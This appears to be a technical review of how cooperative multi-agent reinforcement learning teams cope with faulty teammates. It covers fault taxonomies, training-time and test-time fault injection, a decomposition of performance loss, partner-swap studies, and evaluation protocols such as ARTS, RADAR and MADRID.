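# Robustness of learned cooperative policies to faults in training and at test time

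## What is a fault in a learned team, and when can it be injected?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several robots or programs by trial and error to work as a team. Researchers use it, mainly in simulation, to control drone swarms, groups of robots, traffic signals and power grids. Members of such a team can fail when, for example, a motor seizes, a camera returns noise or a radio link drops. Researchers inject faults, either during training or only after it ends, to find out how the rest of the team performs.

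*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which three simulated robots chase a moving target. Each can see and transmit only over a limited range, and the second robot starts between the other two and relays their messages. With all three working, the team catches the target at step 23. When the second robot breaks down, it can no longer move, see or transmit. The other two still close in on the target, but then they wander on the spot in a corner of the map while the target escapes, and the 35 steps allowed for the task run out. These two robots were in working order and did what they had learned to do in a simulator where no robot ever broke down.

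### The team and how it learns

Each robot in the chase is an *agent*. Its *policy* is the learned rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. One run of the task, from the starting positions to capture or the time limit, is an *episode*. At every step the team receives a single number, the *shared reward*, and the total over the episode is the *return*, in which later rewards often count for a little less. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected return. (The chase departs slightly from this scheme, since Shi and colleagues add individual rewards, for avoiding collisions among other things, to the team's reward for a capture.)

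The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of *n* agents, each with its own set of actions and its own set of observations;
- a set of states *s*, with a distribution over starting states;
- a transition function, the probability that the joint action **a** of all the agents moves the world from *s* to *s*′;
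- an observation function, the probability of what the agents then observe;
- one reward function *R*(*s*, **a**) for the whole team;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

A solution is a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ), in which each πᵢ maps agent *i*'s own history of actions and observations to an action. The best joint policy maximises the expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, **a**ₜ)]. The history matters because no agent sees the state. Amato warns that policies based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. For example, an agent that uses only its latest observation may be unable to tell a teammate that has broken down from one that is waiting.

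Most teams learn by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions and even the true state. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of the scheme, but it does make training a separate phase, and the policies no longer change once that phase ends. An experimenter can inject a fault either during training or after it.

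Five learning algorithms recur in the fault studies. Three of them estimate *Q-values*, the expected return from taking a given action after a given history and acting well from then on.

In *independent Q-learning* (IQL), each agent learns Q-values from its own experience, without centralised training, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment changes as the teammates learn, so IQL may never converge. Its Q-values are averages over the teammates' behaviour during training.

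*VDN* (value decomposition networks) trains the agents together by adding up their individual values and fitting the sum to the team's return. *QMIX* replaces the sum with a small neural network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. Because of this restriction, if each agent picks its own best action, the team takes the joint action that the network rates highest. Amato notes that the approach should fail when one agent's right choice depends on what another is doing at the same step.

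*MADDPG* and *MAPPO* instead pair each agent's policy with a *critic*, a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing. The critic uses all the agents' information during training and is discarded afterwards. MADDPG suits continuous actions such as steering or thrust. Amato describes it as no longer widely used, but fault researchers still build on it, and the robots in the chase learned with it. MAPPO clips each policy update so that one batch of experience cannot change the policy too much.

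### Kinds of fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a service departs from correct service, an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the cause of the error. These terms apply at more than one level. If a motor seizes in one of a team of robots pursuing a target, the seized motor is a fault inside that robot, and the robot fails when it stops. For the team, the stopped robot is only an internal error, and the team has not failed until the target gets away. MARL researchers use the terms more loosely, calling any departure of an agent, its sensors, its messages or its hardware from intended behaviour a fault, a malfunction or a crash. The distinction still matters because they almost always measure the team's return, not the state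 of the broken member.

The Dec-POMDP does not model broken agents, so researchers extend it. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds a crash rate α, the probability that each agent crashes at the start of an episode, independently of the others. Shi and colleagues let the probability of a fault depend on the state and the time step. Faults also differ in what breaks, how the broken agent behaves, how long the fault lasts and whether anyone can see it.

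*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and world. An observation fault replaces the true reading with a false one before the policy acts on it. An action fault changes the policy's chosen command before or during execution. A third group of disturbances alters the world or the robot's own body, for example the length of a leg. Hardware faults can show up in any of these ways. In some of the multi-agent tasks, each agent controls one part of a single body, so a faulty leg on a four-legged robot amounts to a failed teammate.

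Communication faults affect the links between agents, so they can occur even when every robot is working properly. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers unreliable radio. If error detection works properly, every form of interference has the same effect, which is that two agents cannot exchange messages for a prolonged period. A simulator can reproduce this by blocking the link between chosen pairs of agents for a series of steps.

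A faulty agent may stop, act at random, or take the most damaging action available. Zhao and colleagues make faulty agents stop in a grid world and act at random in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Besides no longer contributing, an agent that acts at random can also disrupt its teammates. In one of the battles, a crashed soldier's random moves disrupted a healthy soldier nearby, which also stopped acting sensibly.

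Faults also differ in how far the agent departs from its learned policy. In Zhao and colleagues' work, a crashed agent loses its policy altogether. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model an action fault as a mixture, επ̂ + (1 − ε)π, of a faulty policy π̂ and the learned policy π. They set ε to 0.2 when a single agent is faulty and to 0.1 when all of them are. Both groups report on agents that act at random, but the single faulty agent in the second study still follows its learned policy with a weight of 0.8, so the losses in the two studies are not directly comparable.

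Faults differ in how long they last. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a crash lasts for the whole episode. In the chase, a robot can fail at any step and, in most versions of the task, does not recover, so the team has to change plans partway through. The method in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) selects at every step whether an agent malfunctions, and which one, so faults can come and go.

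Faults differ in whether teammates can see them. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. Both kinds occur in the MARL experiments. In the grid world of Zhao and colleagues, an agent observes only its own position and cannot know that its partner has stopped. In the teams that Shi and colleagues train for faults, each agent has a status entry for every teammate that reads "normal", "out of communication range" or "fault". A team with a reliable entry of this kind must react to the fault but need not detect it.

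### Accidents and adversaries

Faults can also be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults, which people introduce to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones, which include natural wear, mistakes and bad decisions. *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2024) lists cyberattacks, network failures and internal flaws as causes of a malfunction, and represents all of them by an agent that acts at random. Random actions are a fair model of a broken controller but a poor model of an attacker, who would choose which robot to target and when.

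Accidental and adversarial faults require different measures of robustness. Accidents occur with some frequency, so the natural measure is the average return over the faults that are likely to occur. For an adversary, the relevant measure is the lowest return that any permitted fault can cause. Some of the worst-case faults in the literature also depend on knowledge that plays no part in an accident such as a seized motor. For example, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues use computes false sensor readings from the policy's inner workings.

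Researchers also use adversaries to prepare teams for accidents, so an adversary in the training procedure does not mean that a study is about security. Mguni and colleagues train one component to pick the agent and the moment at which a malfunction will do the most harm, and a second that may take over the chosen agent's actions. Their stated aim is to make teams tolerate malfunctions, and they use the adversary to find the rare situations in which a malfunction matters. They penalize the adversary for each intervention, or limit the number of interventions, because agents that train against constant interference tend to become too cautious.

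### Trained with or without, tested with or without

Faults may be present or absent in training, and present or absent in testing. That gives four combinations.

| | Tested without faults | Tested with faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without faults** | Ordinary performance | Performance of a team that never met the fault |
| **Trained with faults** | Performance of a prepared team when nothing goes wrong | Performance of a prepared team when something does |

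Studies of test-time faults usually fill the top row. Li and colleagues trained teams in undisturbed simulators and then tested the fixed policies under 13 types of disturbance. Gu and colleagues call this "Post-training". The difference between the two cells is the performance lost to a fault when the team has no chance to adapt.

Studies of training-time faults centre on the lower right cell, and what they can show depends on what they compare it with. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the cell above by testing ordinary QMIX teams and crash-trained teams under the same crashes, which isolates the effect of the training. Gu and colleagues ran their main multi-agent tests with the disturbance present in both training and testing, which they call "In-training". Such a test shows how well a team learns under disturbance, but not how an unprepared team would have done.

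Pina and colleagues cover all four combinations of training and testing with and without faults. They trained one team normally and another with a period of malfunction, then ran each for 100 episodes, with one agent acting at random in the second half. "Trained with faults" can mean different things, however. Their malfunction lasted 200,000 of two million training steps and ended at the halfway point, so the team trained without faults for the entire second half. By contrast, the simplest version of Zhao and colleagues' method keeps the same crash rate throughout training.

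"Training-time" has another meaning in the security literature. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training-time attack as data poisoning, in which an adversary interferes with learning to steer the agent towards a policy the adversary has chosen. Training with faults so that the team can adapt has the opposite purpose. Faults that corrupt the learner's own weights or updates are a third case, because they damage the learning process that the team relies on to adapt.

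### Robustness and resilience

A team can do well in the lower right cell by holding up while a fault lasts, and this is not the same as recovering once it has passed. Li and colleagues complain that MARL researchers use *robustness* and *resilience* interchangeably, and they give each a definition. Both concern a fixed policy π and a disturbance *u* drawn from a specified set:

robustness(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ | start in an ordinary state *s*₀, with *u* present ]

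resilience(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ | start in the state *s*ᵤ that *u* left behind, with *u* gone ]

They illustrate this with a city's power grid. Robustness is how much of its normal performance the grid keeps through sensor noise, shifts in demand or an earthquake. Resilience is how well it returns to stable operation after a blackout. Neither involves further learning, so a resilient team in this sense recovers with the policy it already has.

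By these definitions, most of the experiments described so far measure robustness, including those of Pina and colleagues, whose paper has "resilient" in its title. If a crash lasts until the end of the episode, the team has no time afterwards to recover. To measure resilience in the chase, an experimenter would have to repair the second robot and start timing with the team scattered and the target far away.

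Recovering from unusual states and tolerating persistent noise are separate abilities. Li and colleagues describe policies that recover well from unusual starting positions but fail under persistent noise, because small errors keep disrupting their fine control. They also describe policies that work reliably under constant disturbance but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they rarely encountered such states in training.

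## Why does it matter whether the team learned with the fault?

When a member of a team breaks down, the team loses some of its capability, so its return would fall even if the other members responded perfectly. The others may also respond badly because they trained without faults, which lowers the return further. Training with faults can reduce only this second loss. An experiment that adds faults only after training measures both losses together, and separating them requires a second team trained with the fault.

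### Splitting the loss

Let J(π, c) be the expected return of a joint policy π under fault condition c, where c is 0 if nothing breaks and f if the fault occurs. Let π₀ be the best policy when nothing breaks and πf the best policy when the fault occurs. A test-time experiment trains π₀, breaks something and reports the drop J(π₀, 0) − J(π₀, f). Subtracting J(πf, f) and adding it back splits the drop into two parts:

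J(π₀, 0) − J(π₀, f) = [J(π₀, 0) − J(πf, f)] + [J(πf, f) − J(π₀, f)]

drop = unavoidable loss + adaptation gain

The *unavoidable loss* is how much the fault lowers performance even when the team has prepared for it as well as possible. The *adaptation gain* is how much that preparation improves performance once the fault happens.

The adaptation gain cannot be negative, because πf is by definition the best policy under the fault. The unavoidable loss cannot be negative either, provided that a healthy agent can do whatever the broken one does. A healthy robot can stand still or move at random, so a full team can always imitate a team with a crashed member, and its best policy must earn at least as much reward.

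The size of the drop in performance does not show how much of it was unavoidable and how much training with the fault could have prevented. In the chase described earlier, the target escaped after the relay robot broke down, but that run alone does not show whether the remaining two robots could have caught it. If they could not, training with breakdowns would not have prevented any of the loss.

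Learning the policy suited to a fault can also lower a team's return when the fault is absent. This loss, J(π₀, 0) − J(πf, 0), is the *price of robustness*. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, argue that robustness "may not be desirable at any price" and propose a training scheme that makes the trade-off between reward and robustness explicit. Mguni and colleagues' penalty on their adversary's interventions also controls this trade-off, since a higher penalty confines the malfunctions to the states where they do most harm.

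### Two agents and two tasks

Zhao and colleagues motivate their work with an example in which two agents have two tasks to finish. If neither agent crashes, the best plan is for each to do one task, but that plan fails if either crashes. Here are illustrative values of the quantities above for such a case.

Suppose that each finished task is worth 5. Under policy S ("separate"), each agent does its own task and stops. Under policy C ("check"), each agent does its own task, then checks the other's and finishes it if necessary. Checking subtracts 1 for each working agent.

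| | No crash | One agent crashed |
|---|---|---|
| **S: own task only** | 10 | 5 |
| **C: own task, then check** | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

When both agents work, a team that plays S earns 10 points and a team that plays C earns 8, so the price of robustness is 2. After a crash, the team that plays S earns 5 and the team that plays C earns 9. Of the 5 points that the S team loses in the crash, 1 is therefore unavoidable loss and the other 4 are adaptation gain.

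C earns more with a crash than without one because a crashed agent avoids the penalty for checking. C's drop is therefore −1. C is the worse choice if crashes are rare, but ranking teams by drop alone would hide this because its drop looks excellent.

If one agent crashes with probability *p*, S earns 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 10 − 5*p* on average and C earns 8(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 8 + *p*, so C is better only when *p* is above 1/3. Letting just one of the agents check earns 9 − 2*p*, exactly halfway between S and C, so it never does better than the better of the two.

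Training at a realistic crash rate of 10% therefore teaches the team S, which earns 9.5 on average against 8.1 for C. The team may see thousands of crashes during training and still learn no fallback, because S maximises the expected return. In the decomposition, πf is the best policy given that the fault occurs, but a team trained on mostly healthy episodes and a few faulty ones learns the best policy for that mixture, which here is π₀. Comparing the two teams would give an adaptation gain of zero, even though another policy earns 4 points more in every crash.

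The threshold depends on how the crash rate is defined. Zhao and colleagues let each agent crash independently, so a working agent's partner has crashed with probability α. Checking then gains 5α on average and loses 1, so it is worthwhile only if α is above 20%. The highest rate they test is 10%.

Which policy is better also depends on the rewards. If finishing a task earns *v* and each check subtracts *k*, C is better when the crash rate *p* exceeds 2*k*/(*v* + *k*). With tasks worth 50 instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 4%, and training at a 10% crash rate would teach C. A designer who wants a fallback can either raise the reward for finishing tasks, if the original figure understated the harm of missing one, or crash agents more often in training than they will crash in use. With the original rewards, crashing agents more often in training produces a team that does better in each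 crash but worse on average.

All this assumes that an agent cannot tell whether its partner has crashed. If crashes are visible, each agent can check only when needed, and the team earns 10 without a crash and 9 with one, or 10 − *p* on average. That beats S by 4*p* and C by 2 − 2*p*, so checking only when needed is the best policy at any crash rate between 0 and 1, and training with a 10% crash rate gives the team a reason to learn it. Robustness no longer lowers the team's score without a crash, because a status signal replaces the checks that lost C 2 points.

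An agent that must infer a crash from what it observes falls somewhere in between. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves that a team that keeps updating its beliefs about which agents are faulty does at least as well in the long run as one that acts only on the prior probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues observed something like policy S in a StarCraft II battle. Their team had eight Stalkers, which are fast and shoot from a distance, against three enemy Stalkers and five Zealots, which fight at close range. With enough agents working, the team could win simply by attacking, and QMIX teams trained without crashes learned only this. When some agents had crashed, it was better for part of the team to lure the Zealots away while the rest shot the enemy Stalkers, and a team trained with crashes did this. Zhao and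 colleagues conclude that once a simple winning strategy exists, training gives little incentive to look for another. Their evidence comes from watching individual battles, so it illustrates the argument but does not measure how often it applies.

### Which faults are worth training on?

The adaptation gain is closely related to *regret*, a measure used in research on training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) defines regret as the best payoff achievable in a setting minus the payoff the agent obtained there. For a team that plays π₀ under fault f, regret equals J(πf, f) − J(π₀, f).

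Dennis and colleagues wanted to generate useful practice mazes for a single agent. An adversary that only minimises the agent's return tends to wall off the goal, and no agent can learn from an impossible maze. Their method, PAIRED, therefore trains a second agent in the same mazes and rewards the adversary for the gap between the two agents' returns. Both agents fail equally in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for it and has to find mazes that are hard but solvable.

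The same reasoning applies to faults. In the two-task example, an adversary that minimises the team's return would crash both agents. The team would lose all 10 points whatever it did, so it would have nothing to practise. An adversary rewarded for regret would crash only one agent, because 4 points then depend on how the other reacts.

Regret has a weakness when faults are hidden. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that regret can stay high even when the agent already acts optimally given what it can observe. For example, when a hidden crash occurs in 10% of episodes, S is the best available policy but still has a regret of 4 in every crash. More practice with crashes could remove that regret only by moving the team to C, which would score 2 points less in the other 90% of episodes.

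### Unfamiliar observations

A team that plays S fails in a crash because it skips checking, which benefits it when there is no crash. Real teams also fail in ways that bring no such benefit. A fault changes what the healthy agents observe, so a fixed policy may receive inputs that it never trained on. The network still produces an action, but training never shaped its response to such inputs. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation for why the healthy soldier stopped acting sensibly beside a crashed one. They suggest that teams trained with crashes avoided the problem because abnormal observations were familiar to them.

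A drone experiment comes close to isolating this cause. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. They trained one policy only in teams of five and another in teams of one to eight. No drones failed during training. They then tested both policies on teams that started with five drones and lost some permanently at random, always leaving at least one in the air. As failures became more frequent, the success rate fell sharply for the policy trained only in teams of five but stayed high for the one trained in teams of different sizes.

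In this simulator, a failed drone disappears from its teammates' observations, so a team of five that loses one drone becomes a team of four. The policy trained with mixed team sizes had already started many episodes with four drones. Adding failures to its training did not consistently improve it further. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the difference between the policies trained with and without failures may be due to chance. The drones also had reliable information about each other's positions, which makes losing a teammate much easier to handle than having one that stays in view and misbehaves.

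Teams described as "trained without faults" can thus have had very different preparation. This cause depends on whether training covered the situations that follow a fault, whatever led the team into them.

Even exact optimisation may not determine the measured drop, because π₀ need not be unique. If checking were free in the two-task example, S and C would both earn 10 without a crash, but with one S would earn 5 and C would earn 10. Fault-free training would favour neither, so the measured drop would be 5 or 0 depending on which policy the algorithm happened to find. A single training run could not reveal this dependence.

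### Reliance on familiar teammates

Mguni and colleagues note that centralised training lets agents form expectations about teammates whose actions they cannot see, and that a malfunction makes those expectations wrong. In the two-task example, the value that an agent playing S learns for stopping after its own task includes the 5 points its partner is about to earn. That estimate was correct in every fault-free training episode, but it is wrong after a crash, and a policy that no longer updates cannot correct it.

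Researchers can measure this reliance without introducing a fault. They train several teams separately, changing only the random seed, and then swap members between teams. Every agent still works and is competent, so there should be little unavoidable loss, and most of the drop in performance must come from the mismatch between partners.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared pairs of independently learning agents that had learned together with mixed pairs that had not. In a simulated game of laser tag on a small map, pairs that had learned together earned 30.44 points between them and mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where players could see less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. It was only 0.3% in gathering apples and 2.2% in walking to a destination, two games that did not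 seem to require coordination. Laser tag players score by hitting each other, so the laser tag losses show reliance on a familiar co-player, not strictly on a teammate. Training each agent against a mixture of other policies reduced the loss on the larger map to 15.0%.

A drop in performance after partners are swapped can have two causes. The new partner may lead the agent into states it has never seen, or the two may have learned incompatible conventions, such as different signals for the same thing. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes, beginning with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal from the light bulb that comes on. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses, so Bob does not need to know her habits. Pairs that had learned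 together still failed when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then used *Overcooked*, a popular test in which two simulated cooks share a kitchen. They trained ten agents separately, each partnered with a copy of itself. In a second version, they let the ten agents play with one another, saved every tenth state from those games, and started each agent's training episodes from the saved states. The agents still learned only with copies of themselves, so they could not develop shared conventions, but they practiced in states that a stranger might lead them into.

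| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: other partners | With saved states: own partner | With saved states: other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In the Forced Coordination kitchen, unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the loss. In the other two they explain a good part of it. (Two simpler kitchens showed almost no loss to begin with.)

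The result was different when the cooks had to share information. In new kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe, agents trained in the ordinary way invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In one of these kitchens, they scored 154 with their own partner and −55 with others. Practice in saved states raised the score with other partners only to −17. An agent can't read a signal whose meaning it never learned, even if it has seen every state. Faulty teammates can cause both problems at once, since a robot that acts at random creates unfamiliar states and sends meaningless signals.

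Agents can depend on a type of partner as well as on a particular one. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained within a population of partners scored 277.9 with new partners produced by the same training procedure and 242.9 with partners produced by other procedures. Agents trained with slow and inconsistent partners did not show this dependence, and in this task their training did not measurably reduce their performance with competent partners.

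This kind of reliance is common but not inevitable. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested five separately trained sets of simulated drivers in every pairing, and mixed pairs did about as well as pairs from the same training run. This may be because driving offers fewer opportunities for private conventions than cooking from a hidden recipe.

### When the learned policies are not the best ones

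The adaptation gain cannot be negative if π₀ and πf are exact optima. Real algorithms find only approximations to them. Write π̂₀ for the policy that an algorithm actually finds without faults and π̂f for the one it finds with them. The gain that an experimenter measures is then

J(π̂f, f) − J(π̂₀, f) = [J(πf, f) − J(π̂₀, f)] − [J(πf, f) − J(π̂f, f)]

This is the ordinary team's shortfall from the best possible return under the fault, minus the fault-trained team's shortfall. Neither shortfall can be negative, but the difference is negative when the fault-trained team falls further short. Faults make the training signal noisier, and this happens if the noise harms learning more than the practice helps. In one of Zhao and colleagues' battles, tested at a 1% crash rate, teams trained at that fixed rate won 86.9% of the time, against 94.1% for teams trained without crashes.

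Training for robustness can also improve measured performance when there are no faults. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) reports the surprising result that single agents trained to withstand disturbed actions also did better without disturbances. The cooks in the Coordination Ring kitchen improved from 214 to 269 with their own partners after training from more varied starting states. In such cases, ordinary training had not found π₀, and the added variety helped the algorithm find a better policy.

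Experimenters rarely know a learned policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the optimum. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a system that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. They had no perfect team to compare it with, so they used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programmed players. Whenever one of these did better than TiZero from the same starting position, the difference was a lower bound on TiZero's regret. They found many such positions, including some near the opponent's goal, although most of the comparison players were weaker overall.

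A team trained with faults provides the same kind of lower bound. If it does better than the ordinary team under the fault, at least the difference was avoidable loss. If it does no better, the loss may have been unavoidable, or the training may have missed a good response.

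## How are the two kinds of experiment run?

The drop in performance, the adaptation gain and the price of robustness are all differences between two returns. The number of teams the researchers train, and the faults each team encounters in training and testing, determine which of these differences an experiment can measure.

### Four protocols

A *test-time-only* experiment measures how much an unprepared team loses:

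1. Train a team with every agent working.
2. Stop all learning, so that the policies stay fixed.
3. Run the team without faults and record its average return.
4. Run it again from the same starting positions, this time with faults.
5. Subtract the second average from the first, then repeat everything with newly trained teams.

The result is the drop, J(π̂₀, 0) − J(π̂₀, f). The training in step 1 does not depend on the fault, so researchers can test the same team under any number of faults.

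A *matched* experiment measures what preparation is worth when the team prepared for the right faults:

1. Specify a distribution of faults: which agents fail, when and how.
2. Train one team with faults from this distribution and another without faults, using the same algorithm and the same amount of training.
3. Stop all learning.
4. Test both teams under new faults from the same distribution.
5. Subtract the ordinary team's return from the prepared team's.

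The result is the measured adaptation gain. Testing both teams without faults as well gives the price of robustness.

A *shifted* experiment measures the cost of preparing for the wrong faults:

1. Specify two distributions, A and B, that differ in, for example, how often agents fail.
2. Train one team with faults from A and another with faults from B.
3. Stop all learning and test both teams under B.
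4. Subtract the A team's return from the B team's.

A version that needs less compute trains a team only under A and compares its returns under A and B. That comparison is harder to interpret because any team may get lower returns under B. Mguni and colleagues use shifted tests only in the hardest of their three difficulty bands.

A *full cross* combines all of these:

1. List several fault conditions, including one without faults.
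2. Train a team under each condition.
3. Stop all learning and test every team under every condition.
4. Enter the results in a table with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition.

Lamenza and colleagues trained policies for data-collecting drones at three values of the probability that a drone fails at any given step, then tested each policy at all three values. The table below shows the percentage of missions completed, out of 2,000 per cell.

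| Failure probability in training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.0005 | Tested at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.66 |
| 0.0005 | 99.09 | 99.09 | 98.92 |
| 0.002 | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.60 |

Each row shows how one team's performance changes as failures become more common, and each column compares different teams under the same failures. The diagonal holds the matched tests, in which failures are as common as they were in training. In the last column, the team trained at 0.002 completed 99.60% of missions and the team trained without failures completed 99.66%, so the adaptation gain is −0.06 percentage points. In the first column, the price of robustness for the team trained at 0.002 is zero.

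The table also shows a ceiling effect. The ordinary team already succeeded in 99.66% of missions under the most frequent failures, so no team could have done more than 0.34 percentage points better. Completion times can differ more. Under those failures, the ordinary team took 31.16 seconds on average and the team trained at 0.0005 took 37.15.

### What researchers need to report

Two experiments with a "10% fault rate" may have little in common. To compare them, a reader needs to know:

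- which agents can fail, and whether any are exempt, like the last drone in Lamenza and colleagues' tests;
- when a fault starts and how long it lasts;
- how often faults occur, and whether the rate is per episode, per step or per agent;
- what a faulty agent does;
- whether the other agents receive a signal that a teammate has failed;
- how many teams the researchers trained from different random seeds, and how many episodes they tested each for.

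How many episodes contain a fault depends heavily on whether the fault rate is per episode or per step. If one agent crashes in 10% of episodes, the other 90% have no faults. If each step has a 10% chance of a malfunction, as in some of Mguni and colleagues' tests, 99.5% of 50-step episodes contain at least one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools, is a good example of how to specify faults. It lists seven faults and the share of each, from timeouts (30%) to empty responses (2%).

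Running more test episodes gives a more precise score for one trained team, but measuring how much teams trained in the same way differ requires more training seeds. Lamenza and colleagues ran 2,000 missions for each cell of their table but trained only one team per row. Mguni and colleagues trained with three seeds and ran more than 100 episodes at each evaluation. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) proposes common rules for the field, but fault studies still differ on every item in the list above.

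### Two early designs: ARTS and RADAR

Some of these choices go back to two studies from the start of the decade. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained some agents to play the part of failures. The agents worked in a simulated factory with 25 machines joined by conveyor belts. There were four or eight agents, and each had to visit machines to complete four jobs and then reach the exit. Most places had room for only one agent, so a single misbehaving agent could block the others.

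Their method, ARTS (Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme), trains two policies for each position in the team. The *protagonist* is the working agent. The *antagonist* represents its failed counterpart, and its reward is the negative of the team's. The *antagonist ratio* is the share of the team that antagonists replace, which was 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ and stayed fixed throughout a training run. Training repeats three steps:

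1. Choose at random which agents the antagonists will replace.
2. Run an episode in which the protagonists cannot tell who the antagonists are.
3. Update the protagonists to raise the return and the antagonists to lower it.

For testing, the researchers skipped step 3 and paired protagonists from one training run with antagonists from another. They trained 50 teams for each setting. For each combination of settings, they drew 50 pairings and ran 100 episodes with each. They used the share of protagonists that finished their jobs and left as the score, rather than the return, because a full team would always earn a higher return than a depleted one.

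In the four-agent factory, teams of independent Q-learners that had trained with more antagonists withstood antagonists better. Training with antagonists also made agents cautious, since they could not tell which teammates would block them. In the eight-agent factory, teams trained at a ratio of ¾ did worse when their partners were ordinary cooperative agents. But those partners came from a different training run, so unfamiliar conventions may explain part of this loss.

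The trained antagonists can also be used to test other teams. Phan and colleagues found that the antagonists stopped more protagonists from finishing than randomly acting agents did, and concluded that antagonists reveal flaws more reliably. But the random agents made up half of the team in these tests, while the antagonists they were compared with made up at least three quarters, so some of the difference may be due only to the antagonists' larger share of the team.

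A year later, *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) dropped the fixed ratio because designers rarely know in advance how many agents will fail. Its method, RADAR, draws a new ratio at random every ten episodes, and the protagonists and antagonists take turns learning. RADAR builds on VDN, which can handle any number of agents because it adds up their individual values.

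They also proposed a scheme for comparing different learning methods under the same failures:

1. Before training the teams under comparison, train a separate set of test agents. These were ten cooperative teams, plus ten sets of antagonists for each of the ratios ¼, ½ and ¾.
2. Replace part of each team with these test agents. The cooperative ones replace half of it.
3. Divide the team's score by the number of its own agents still taking part.
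4. Report the lowest score across all 40 test cases.

Every method faces the same test agents, so none gets an easier opponent. Without the division in step 3, cases with few antagonists would dominate the results, since more working agents complete more jobs. The researchers preferred the lowest score to the average because especially high scores in some cases can hide a failure in another when averaged. They trained each method 20 times and ran each test case 50 times per evaluation.

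RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of four tasks. In the fourth, a small pursuit game, methods trained without antagonists did about as well. This worst case is only the worst of 40 cases, so a team may have a weakness that none of the test agents exploits. Dividing the score by the number of working agents does not make the cases equally hard, because antagonists can make the task impossible for any team. For the four-agent factory, Phan and colleagues therefore also reported the best score any team could expect when antagonists block the entrance, since any loss down to that level is unavoidable.

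### Searching for failures with regret

A fixed test suite covers only the situations its designers included. An automated search can find others, but it needs a measure of failure. Regret, the shortfall from the best attainable return, is suitable because it excludes situations that no team could handle.

MADRID, the search in which Samvelyan and colleagues compared the football system TiZero with 51 reference teams, uses regret in this way. It varies the starting positions of the players and the ball and does not inject faults. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and repeats these steps:

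1. Pick a stored starting position and the reference team stored with it.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. From the new position, play the reference team against TiZero, and TiZero against itself. A goal counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0.
4. Subtract TiZero's result from the reference team's, averaging over four repetitions.
5. Store the new position if this difference is larger than the one on record for the same reference team and the same area of the pitch.

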